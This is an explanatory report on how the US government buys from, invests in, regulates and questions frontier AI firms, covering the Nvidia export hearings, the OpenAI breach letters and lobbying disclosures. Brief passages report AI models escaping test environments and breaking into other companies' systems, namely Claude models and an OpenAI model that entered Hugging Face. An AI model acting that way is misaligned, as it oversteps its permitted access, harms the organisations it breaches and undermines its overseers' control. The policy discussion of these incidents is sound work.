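# Governments as Customers, Investors and Regulators of Frontier AI Firms, and How Lawmakers Scrutinise Them

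## The firms, the branches of government and the roles each plays

A frontier AI firm trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is a very large computer program that engineers train instead of writing by hand. They run huge quantities of text, code and images through specialised chips, and the program adjusts until it can answer questions, write software and operate other programs. The best-known American examples of these firms are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Chipmakers such as Nvidia supply them. Governments question these firms, buy from them, regulate them and sometimes seek to invest in them. In the United States during 2025 and 2026, one administration has often held several of those roles at once, and people disagree sharply about whether that is a strength or a danger.

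### A short list of firms

There is no agreed definition of frontier AI. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), some definitions compare a model with others of its day, some also consider the risk it poses, some count only the computing power used to train it, and some writers dismiss the term as hype. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company pledges from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, use a comparative definition, under which a frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. This threshold rises as models improve, which suits a pledge but is awkward in a statute, because a firm cannot tell from it whether the law will cover its next product.

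California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the National Law Review. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to perform that many. The law places the heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

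Few companies come near either line. President Trump gathered the industry at the White House on 29 September 2026 to sign a voluntary safety accord, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the five developers above and Nvidia. The list leaves out Microsoft, which also trains models, and every Chinese developer, but it would still be short if they were added.

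Cost is the main reason governments depend on a few firms for frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of chips and energy for a leading model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. On that trend, a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips, a typical size in 2026, requires three to five billion dollars of capital and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. A government that dislikes one developer's terms can therefore turn to a handful of others, but it has no realistic alternative to using one of them.

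### Why governments care

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The usage policy that applied to defence work in January 2026 allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

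The firms' size also matters to tax receipts, pension funds and national rivalry, whatever their products do. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising funds at about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). California's legislators had an industry to protect as well as the public. Even their safety statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), opens with a finding that the state leads the world in AI innovation.

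Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology. Smaller harms have already happened, including four cases reported by Anthropic in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

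### Who does what in Washington and the states

Committees of Congress, each of which oversees an area of policy, question both agencies and companies. They write letters, hold hearings and can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The president cannot dismiss their members, although a committee run by the president's own party is usually less willing to hold awkward hearings. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections, and in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale told AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress.

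The Pentagon (the US defence department, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) has the most at stake of any buyer. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchases that other parts of government can use. Both agencies answer to the president, but the GSA's August 2025 agreement with Anthropic covered all three branches of government, making Claude available to the legislators who question the company and the judges who hear its lawsuits.

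Investment belongs mainly to two cabinet departments, Commerce and the Treasury. Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that Commerce agreed in May 2026 to give IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies $2.013 billion in quantum computing grants in return for shares. The Treasury held the government's shares in banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Public ownership of shares in frontier AI firms was still a proposal in mid-2026. The suggested stakes ranged from 5%, which OpenAI floated, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, to 50%, which Senator Bernie Sanders wanted.

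Regulation is the hardest role to define. For cars, a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets safety standards. The nearest federal counterpart for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. Firms submit to those tests voluntarily, so CAISI is a regulator only in a loose sense. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the old abbreviation remains more familiar. On the day of the White House accord, Trump signed an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

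CAISI now shares this work with other federal bodies. An executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, it also gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA roles in a framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that neither AI nor cybersecurity was a core competence of the Treasury. Another difficulty is that the Treasury, a natural candidate to manage public shares in AI firms, now also helps to police their models. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*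 (2026). The framework is formally voluntary, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

Voters elect most state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, and none answers to the president. California's can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, the state's frontier AI statute, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The president therefore commands the federal bodies that test frontier models but not the state officials who can seek fines under such a statute.

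The Pentagon, the GSA, the Treasury, Commerce and, through Commerce, CAISI all sit in one chain of command, which may be getting shorter. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads that group, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

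### Leverage, conflicts of interest and capture

Leverage is the ability to change what a firm does by giving or withholding something it wants. A supermarket that buys most of a dairy's milk can make the dairy change its bottles without owning the dairy. A government can offer or withhold a contract, capital, a licence or a good reputation. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes Washington as moving from regulating AI companies to negotiating leverage over them, though the contrast is a little too neat because the threat of regulation is itself one of the oldest kinds of leverage.

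An institutional conflict of interest is a clash between two duties of the same public body. For example, a town council might run a car park and also decide whether a competitor may open one next door. The council would lose parking income by approving the competitor, so the conflict exists even if every councillor is honest. A personal conflict of interest is a clash between an official's public duty and that official's own money, job prospects or family interests, as when a planning officer has to rule on a sister's building permit. The officer can hand the file to a colleague, but an institutional conflict affects the whole body, so the usual remedy is to give the two duties to separate bodies.

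Regulatory capture means regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. A taxi commission is captured if it refuses new licences year after year because only the existing owners come to its meetings, even if nobody has paid a bribe. Capture is easy to confuse with a conflict of interest, which is a situation rather than a result. An official with shares in a company may still rule against it, so proof of the shareholding is a reason to examine the ruling but does not settle whether it was a bad one.

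### Why combine the roles, and why not

One argument for combining these roles is that buyers find out things an outside regulator has to ask for. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing its facilities for Top Secret work. An agency with CAISI's budget could hardly match that, and would presumably gain from seeing the results.

Another argument is that if AI makes a few companies enormously rich, a public stake gives everyone else some of the gain. As Trump put it, "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies." There is also an argument for coordinating policy from the White House. If the Pentagon and the Commerce Department tell a firm different things, it will follow whichever suits it, and a single White House group can in principle prevent that. Some who welcome CAISI's move closer to the president expect it to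 give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

The opposing worry is that a government's ties to AI firms could weaken its oversight of them. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* grants that a public stake could give firms legitimacy and political cover, but notes that a small amount of equity may cost them less than tough regulation or a break-up. A state that owns part of a company may investigate it less keenly, and has a motive to favour it over rivals when awarding contracts and licences. Critics of the CAISI arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry.

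The 2008 bank rescue is the obvious precedent, but the pseudonymous blogger scenarica argues in *The Shareholder's Brake* that it is less reassuring than it seems. Washington designed its stakes in the banks to be temporary and mostly non-voting, because permanent ownership would compromise it as a regulator. It also helped that owner and regulator both wanted healthy banks. With frontier AI, the regulator may need to hold back the product that the shareholder is counting on. This contrast is overdrawn, since bank supervisors often order banks to hold more capital than shareholders would like, but a delayed model is a much bigger loss to its owner than a higher capital requirement.

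Combining these roles can also make a government harsher, at least towards firms that argue with it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism by cutting the company off from government business. A Washington appeals court had refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's measures, as Fried notes. Adam Thierer objects more broadly in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or shared wealth, and that Americans should reject them for AI too.

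The first position, put as a hypothesis, is that a government with several roles learns more about the firms, wins the public a share of the gains and makes consistent demands. If so, what purchasing officials learn should turn up in safety rules, and enforcement should be as strict against the government's own suppliers as against other firms. The second is that such a government goes easy on firms it depends on or part-owns, steers business to its friends and punishes critics. Signs of this would be officials dropping investigations after a deal, contracts following political loyalty, and firms losing work soon after speaking out. Both hypotheses could be true, since a government may learn a great deal and use it badly. Evidence of punishment will be easier to find than evidence of leniency, because a punished company can sue and create a record, whereas officials who quietly decide not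 to write a rule leave almost none.

Questioning firms and regulating them mostly support each other, because testimony in a hearing can become the basis of a rule. Every other pair of roles conflicts in some way, and the conflict between investing in a firm and regulating it looks the most serious.

| Role | Main US bodies | What the government wants | What the firm wants | Where it clashes with other roles |
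|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | Committees of Congress (independent of the president) | Facts on the record; someone to hold responsible | To keep its secrets and reputation, and head off hostile laws | **Buying:** a hearing can embarrass a supplier that agencies rely on. **Investing:** damaging testimony lowers the value of public shares. |
| Buying | Pentagon, GSA (both answer to the president) | Capable models with few limits on their use | Revenue, prestige and a say over how customers use its models | **Regulating:** an agency that needs a model has reason to resist rules that delay it, or to use rules to force better terms. **Investing:** officials may prefer a part-owned firm to a better rival. |
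| Investing | Commerce, Treasury (both answer to the president) | A public share of the gains; a strong domestic industry | Capital, political cover, protection from harsher measures | **Regulating:** a strict rule can cost the government money as a shareholder. |
| Regulating | CAISI (answers to the president through Commerce); state attorneys general (independent of the president) | Safe models and early warning of dangerous ones | Light, predictable rules that bind its rivals too | **Buying** and **investing**, as above. |

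## Questioning AI executives through letters, hearings and subpoenas

A committee of Congress can question an AI company, publish the answers and write laws based on them, but it cannot fine the company, cancel its contracts or recall its models. The committee's tools range from a private conversation to a vote for criminal prosecution. Members usually start with the gentler ones because those need less agreement among colleagues.

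| Tool | Who can use it | What it compels | Risk of a false answer | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | Any member | Nothing | Little, and usually no record exists | Learning the subject; hearing what a firm will not say in public |
| Letter | Any member, though a chair's letter carries more weight | Nothing | Prosecution, if the letter is part of a committee's investigation | Getting specific facts in writing by a set date |
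| Voluntary hearing | The chair, who picks most witnesses | Nothing | Prosecution, for perjury if the witness is under oath | Putting a firm's position on the public record |
| Closed interview | Committee members or their staff | Nothing, if voluntary | The same as at a hearing | Long, detailed questioning with follow-ups |
| Subpoena | A committee, or a chair acting for it | Attendance, testimony or documents | The same as at a hearing | A witness has refused, or records may disappear |
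| Contempt | The full House or Senate, by vote | Nothing directly; it punishes defiance of a subpoena | None, since it punishes refusal and not lying | Negotiation over a subpoena has failed |

Two criminal laws create the risks in the fourth column. The perjury law covers sworn testimony, and the false-statements law also covers unsworn answers in an investigation that a committee has authorised, but not remarks made in casual conversation with a senator. Each carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the witness knew the answer was false, so a cautious lawyer will prefer that a witness say "I don't recall" rather than guess.

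### How far each tool reaches

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, faced most of these tools within a year. In December 2025 he met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Democrats could not attend, according to Fortune (2025). One Republican, John Kennedy, stayed away because he did not consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on whether to sell chips to China.

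Private meetings have legitimate uses, such as letting an executive explain trade secrets or a senator ask elementary questions without public embarrassment. In July 2026 Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, arranged to meet Huang and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda. Secrecy is easier to defend on a committee that handles classified material, but other members still cannot check what was said.

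On 4 June 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's top Democrat, sent Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a letter inviting him to a public hearing a week later. He would have five minutes to speak before taking questions, according to the text published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Warren could not compel him to come because Republicans ran the committee. He declined and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales* reported. The offer had some merit, since engineers on site could probably explain chip tracking better than a chief executive could in five minutes, but they would not be under oath. Huang later had a private dinner with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026),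 Warren complained that he could not find "even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public."

A committee needs a subpoena to compel testimony or documents. In the House, most committee chairs can issue one alone, while Senate committees generally need a vote or the consent of the top minority member. The courts require a subpoena to serve a legitimate legislative purpose. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court threw out a witness's contempt conviction because a House committee had not made clear how its questions related to its inquiry. People can refuse to answer if the answer might incriminate them, but a company cannot withhold its records on that ground, so a committee that suspects a crime may learn more from a firm's emails than from its chief executive.

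Prosecution for contempt of Congress depends on the Justice Department. After the full House or Senate votes to hold someone in contempt, the case goes to a federal prosecutor, who works for that department. A conviction brings between one month and a year in jail. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, former advisers to President Trump, each served four months in 2024 for defying House subpoenas. But the department declined to charge its own heads, Eric Holder in 2012 and Merrick Garland in 2024, after the House held them in contempt. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but the statute that allows this largely exempts executive-branch officials acting in their official capacity. Congress can therefore enforce a subpoena more easily against an AI executive than against the cabinet secretary who regulates the executive's firm.

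### Jensen Huang's two interrogations

By December 2026 Huang was in a much weaker position to refuse. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) recounts that he resigned in November after acknowledging an affair, and that Nvidia reinstated him at Trump's urging. Lawmakers cared about the affair because the woman, Alice Huang, was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought Nvidia's chips. Megaspeed is under investigation for alleged chip smuggling to China and denies wrongdoing. US officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of connections to Chinese intelligence, but Jensen Huang says he does not believe she is a Chinese asset.

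On 1 December members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. They soon released a 253-page transcript. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that, by the committees' count, he also answered "I don't know" 122 times. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of Foreign Affairs, said that if those answers were truthful, they showed "willful blindness" to national security. Some of the gaps are plausible, since the head of a huge company might well leave a customer's business model to the sales staff. But delegation does not explain why Huang, who said he routinely deleted his messages, could not recall whether he had deleted those he exchanged with the president.

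The public hearing before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December lasted more than three hours. The chair, Tim Scott, gave each senator six minutes instead of the usual five, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, an abridged transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026). Scott asked whether anyone was smuggling chips, and Huang replied, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had previously said Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. He said the leaks occur after computer makers have built the chips into machines and sold them to data centres and cloud companies. He also conceded Nvidia struggles to identify the final users of its chips when they pass through intermediaries.

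Huang's main denial covered only what he and Nvidia believed. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that, to his belief, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. That could be true even if Nvidia's chips reached China in large numbers, or if junior staff had suspicions that they never passed on. When Warren accused him of lying about diversion, he answered similarly that "It was not a lie" because he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. Only internal records could show what Nvidia's compliance staff knew and whom they told.

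Huang's accounts of why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed differed between the two sessions. He told the senators that Nvidia stopped in June 2025 because inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had raised concerns. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports him saying that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia's staff examine "some of the boxes." Two days earlier, according to NPR's account of the House transcript, he had said that he learned of the decision only afterwards and did not know the reason for it. His staff may have briefed him in between. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the China committee, alleged "discrepancies" between the two appearances in ABC News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'certainly didn't tell us the whole truth'* (2026). People outside the room needed the House transcript to compare the two accounts.

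Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave the House panels nine hours of testimony on 2 December. Mast said that it "absolutely" contradicted Huang's testimony, while Nvidia said that it built on Huang's (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said Teter had testified to having direct access to shape the Commerce Department's export rules before they came out, and to sharing draft directives with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Nvidia said the testimony covered its compliance programme and new safeguards. Agencies often consult companies on draft rules because the companies know how their products work. That reason would not justify passing the drafts to Chinese customers, and if Kim's account is right, it may be the most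 important thing lawmakers learned that week.

### The White House and the Commerce Department

Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his absence from the company. He also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). In the House transcript, Huang said he told the board about the offer, under which officials would assure directors that he posed no national security risk and had not "engaged in any unlawful conduct." Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the China committee, had said on television that Vance called the board to urge Huang's reinstatement. That may also be true, but it goes further than what Huang said in the transcript.

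The offer is troubling even on the milder account, because the administration licenses Nvidia's exports, takes a share of the revenue from some of them, and was investigating one of Nvidia's customers when it offered to vouch for Nvidia's chief executive. During the Senate hearing, Trump posted that the federal investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise," and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). The White House says in its defence that its policy has been consistent and that the most advanced chips must go to American companies. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

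The value of that assurance depends on how thoroughly anyone has investigated. Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling. "Not that I recall," he said, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He also knew of no request from law enforcement to preserve or hand over records. Investigators sometimes work for months before approaching a company's chief executive, so his answers do not prove that no one was investigating, but senators can now put that specific question to the department.

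They also have questions for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department writes and enforces the export rules. Lotz and Pantazi describe a growing belief within the administration that Lutnick was delaying action against Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department and others had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of companies that raise security concerns, but that Commerce "has the pen." A report of delay does not prove a bad motive, and Lutnick had yet to give his side under questioning.

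Lutnick agreed to testify, backed out, and then agreed again for 17 December. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, moved to authorise a subpoena in case he changed his mind again. The committee approved it by voice vote with no audible opposition, so Scott can issue it without another vote if Lutnick doesn't appear. Tillis also applied pressure through nominations, saying that Lutnick's wavering had "cost him two more holds," meaning that senators had blocked quick votes on two more nominees for Commerce posts. Lutnick promised on X to attend. Given the Justice Department's record on contempt, the holds may have worried him more than the subpoena.

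Much of the hearing was theatre. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say." Tillis spent half of his six minutes praising Huang, who barely got to speak, according to Decoding Fox News. The senators also spent a lot of time on the affair. It was somewhat relevant to security, since such a relationship could expose an executive to blackmail, but the details were already in the House transcript. Some of the best exchanges were plain arguments about policy. Katie Britt, a Republican, asked why Nvidia should sell any chips to a country that Huang agreed was a threat, and he answered that older American products should compete abroad if the government allows it. His reason, given in his written statement to the House, was that Huawei may grow to fill the gap if American suppliers leave. Britt called his position "totally unacceptable," but the exchange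 made their disagreement clear to viewers.

### The letters to OpenAI and Senator Hawley's hearing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Two senators wrote to Altman on 10 September, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and asked for details of this and other incidents of models "going rogue." Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing its models' risks.

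OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, replied through the press. He called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and said the company had investigated it at length and published a detailed report. Many companies do less after a security failure. But OpenAI chose what to include in its report, and the quoted statement did not address Van Hollen's request for access. That request was arguably better than Hawley's, because cybersecurity agencies can examine technical evidence that a senator's office would struggle to interpret. Hawley, however, had more power to press his request, since he chaired a subcommittee and Van Hollen was in the minority.

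Hawley held a hearing on 30 September and invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said that the invitation had arrived only five days before the hearing and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive to prepare sworn testimony about a security breach. However, OpenAI was among the companies that signed the White House safety accord the day before the hearing, and private meetings leave no public record.

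The hearing still produced useful ideas, because Hawley had called five outside experts. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended compulsory evaluations while developers are building a model and using it internally. He also wanted firms to keep AI agents' written reasoning so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that liability is difficult because hacking laws often require proof of intent, a test legislators wrote for human offenders. He favoured strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

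Hawley's planned bill is milder than that. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply when a company or user deploys an agent to commit crimes. Recklessness is harder to prove than harm, so a careful developer would have a defence that it would not have under strict liability. Most other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China. Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, and Kim said voluntary commitments would not be enough.

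### Altman's changing requests

Altman's absence contrasted with May 2023, when he testified willingly before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could withdraw licences from developers that broke safety rules. Senators of both parties welcomed an executive who asked for regulation. Sceptics suspected that licences would also keep out smaller competitors.

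Two years later, in May 2025, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its Republican chair, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be to America's position in the AI race. Altman said it would be "disastrous." Many people saw this as a reversal, and his emphasis had changed. But Cruz had asked a leading question, and a person could consistently support licences for a few very powerful systems while opposing a broad approval process. Nobody can tell from the exchange whether Altman still supported such licences, because Cruz was a friendly questioner and had no reason to ask.

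By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was saying it wanted federal safety legislation that "materially raises the safety bar." That phrase could cover anything from a duty to report incidents to a requirement to obtain a licence. To find out what OpenAI meant, a committee could ask it in writing whether it would support a law allowing the government to block a model's release, and under what conditions.

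### Judging whether a hearing worked

Political scientists have studied congressional hearings in general far more than hearings on AI. For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You (2023) assembled records of 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and whom they invite. For *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park (2021) used human ratings to train a program that scored members' statements in 12,820 House hearings for grandstanding. Scores were higher among minority-party members when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and on committees whose subjects the president dominates, such as foreign affairs. Warren's opening speech, in which she accused Huang of one lie after another, fits that pattern, but Ricketts, a member of the majority,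 does not.

The closest evidence on whether oversight changes behaviour concerns government agencies. Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018) found that agency failings that drew an oversight hearing were less likely to recur than those that did not. The effect on companies such as Nvidia could well be weaker, because Congress does not set their budgets as it does for most agencies.

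Before Huang testified, Nvidia created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and deployed technology to help detect smuggled chips. Lawmakers can claim some credit, but Nvidia also faced pressure from the press and shareholders, as well as the risk of prosecution. Around the same time, Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, that it had found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls and would delay its quarterly filings. That disclosure resulted from a company investigation and a standing legal duty to report to investors, so Congress did not need to force it.

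To judge whether a hearing failed, a reader can first check whether it produced documents. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve its records "no matter how tangential," which was sensible because the witness routinely deletes messages. But Nvidia could preserve its records without handing them over, and the committee will have achieved little on Megaspeed if it never obtains the inspection reports and the emails about them. A lack of follow-up is another bad sign. The Nvidia inquiry looks better in this respect, with Lutnick due on 17 December and subpoenas for the board under discussion. Scott also urged Huang to support export-control measures that senators hoped to attach to the annual defence bill.

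Committees also waste hearings on matters outside their power. The Banking Committee clearly has authority over export controls, and Scott told Huang that his moral failings were his own affair. Hawley's subcommittee covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. It can investigate an AI incident as a potential disaster, but bills on liability and hacking crimes normally go to the Judiciary Committee. Hawley also sits on that committee, so his hearing could still lead to legislation, but the Judiciary chair would have to take up the bill.

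### When control changes in January 2027

Democrats will take over the committees of both houses in January, which matters most for requests that companies have been able to ignore. Warren is in line to chair the Banking Committee. An invitation like the one Huang declined in June would then come with a credible threat of a subpoena. If Kim, the top Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, becomes its chair, he could press OpenAI for the answers Hawley sought. House subpoenas lapse when the old Congress ends, so new chairs there will have to reissue any they want to keep in force.

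The change could also weaken the Nvidia inquiry. Republican senators defied Trump by expressing anger at Huang, and some of them may be less willing to help a Democratic chair embarrass the president. Democrats will also not control the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute anyone Congress holds in contempt. If an AI executive with the president's support defies a subpoena, committees will probably have to rely on civil suits, which can take longer than the two years before the next election.

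## Tracing lobbying and campaign money from AI firms

WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities to ask AI companies about their financial ties to the administration, including donations to President Trump's White House ballroom. Outsiders can trace much of the industry's political money without a subpoena, because US law requires lobbyists and campaign groups to file regular public reports. Those reports don't cover the ballroom gifts. In October 2025 the White House published a donor list that included Google and Meta but gave no amounts. The public knows about $22 million linked to Google only because its subsidiary YouTube settled a lawsuit Trump brought and the parties filed the terms in court.

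### What the filings contain

A company that employs federal lobbyists must report each quarter roughly what it spent, which bills and subjects its lobbyists raised, and which agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted. It need not name the officials or disclose what it asked for, so a report may list a chip export bill without showing whether the company wanted it to pass. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying generally do not have to register, so Nvidia's Jensen Huang could dine with Republican senators, as he did in June, without being named in any filing.

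Outside lobbying firms report what each client paid them, but an organisation's own total should already include those fees, as LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains. Adding the two sets of reports can therefore easily count the same money twice. For 2025, the combined total is about $6.2 billion, while LegiList's corrected figure is $5.3 billion.

Campaign money is reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A super PAC is a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must name its donors and the candidates it supports or attacks. A non-profit organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can also spend on politics, as long as politics is not its primary activity, and it can usually keep its donors secret. If it gives money to a super PAC, the filing names the non-profit but often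 not the original donors.

The European Union's transparency register gives less detail on spending but more on meetings. Companies estimate their spending once a year, in broad bands. However, commissioners, senior officials and members of the European Parliament publish their meetings with lobbyists, showing whom a firm met and on what subject. In October 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the entries of 733 digital companies and associations and found declared spending of €151 million a year, about a third more than in 2023. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. The register mostly misses lobbying in national capitals, although national ministers vote on EU laws.

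US federal reports have a similar gap because they omit lobbying of state legislatures, which have passed most of America's binding rules on frontier AI. Anyone who wants those figures has to search each state's database.

### The lobbying totals

Meta spends far more on federal lobbying than the younger AI companies, but they are catching up. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's total for the third quarter of 2026, the highest of any big technology firm. The half-year figures below come from company filings that the Financial Times compiled and Digi.no reported in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The 2025 figures come from Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

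| Firm | Federal lobbying | Period | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July to September 2026 | $5.8 million a year earlier |
| Google | About $6.5 million | January to June 2026 | Little changed from previous years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | January to June 2026 | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | January to June 2026 | Nearly doubled |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | July to September 2025 | $80,000 a year earlier |

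By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending more on lobbying than Nvidia, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Companies also lobby through trade associations, which file disclosures under their own names. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts the total for 11 technology and AI companies and their associations at $20 million for January to March.

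These sums are tiny for companies seeking valuations above a trillion dollars. A rise in spending also does not prove a rise in influence, since a company may hire lobbyists in response to losing political support. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* notes that the third-quarter increase came as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of tougher regulation.

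### Following Anthropic's $20 million

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded the group. Most of the press assumed the money would help elect candidates, as in Bloomberg Government's headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

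The FEC filings did not support that. By the time Transformer published *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Public First Action's three allied super PACs had disclosed $3.48 million in spending but only one transfer from the non-profit, of $50,000. Transformer asked Anthropic, which had sold Claude to the Pentagon and other agencies, whether its donation complied with the law that bars government contractors from contributing to federal elections. Anthropic answered that it had restricted the donation from the start so that it could not be used to influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier stories, and Transformer wrote that the confusion probably helped the group look like a match for its richer opponents.

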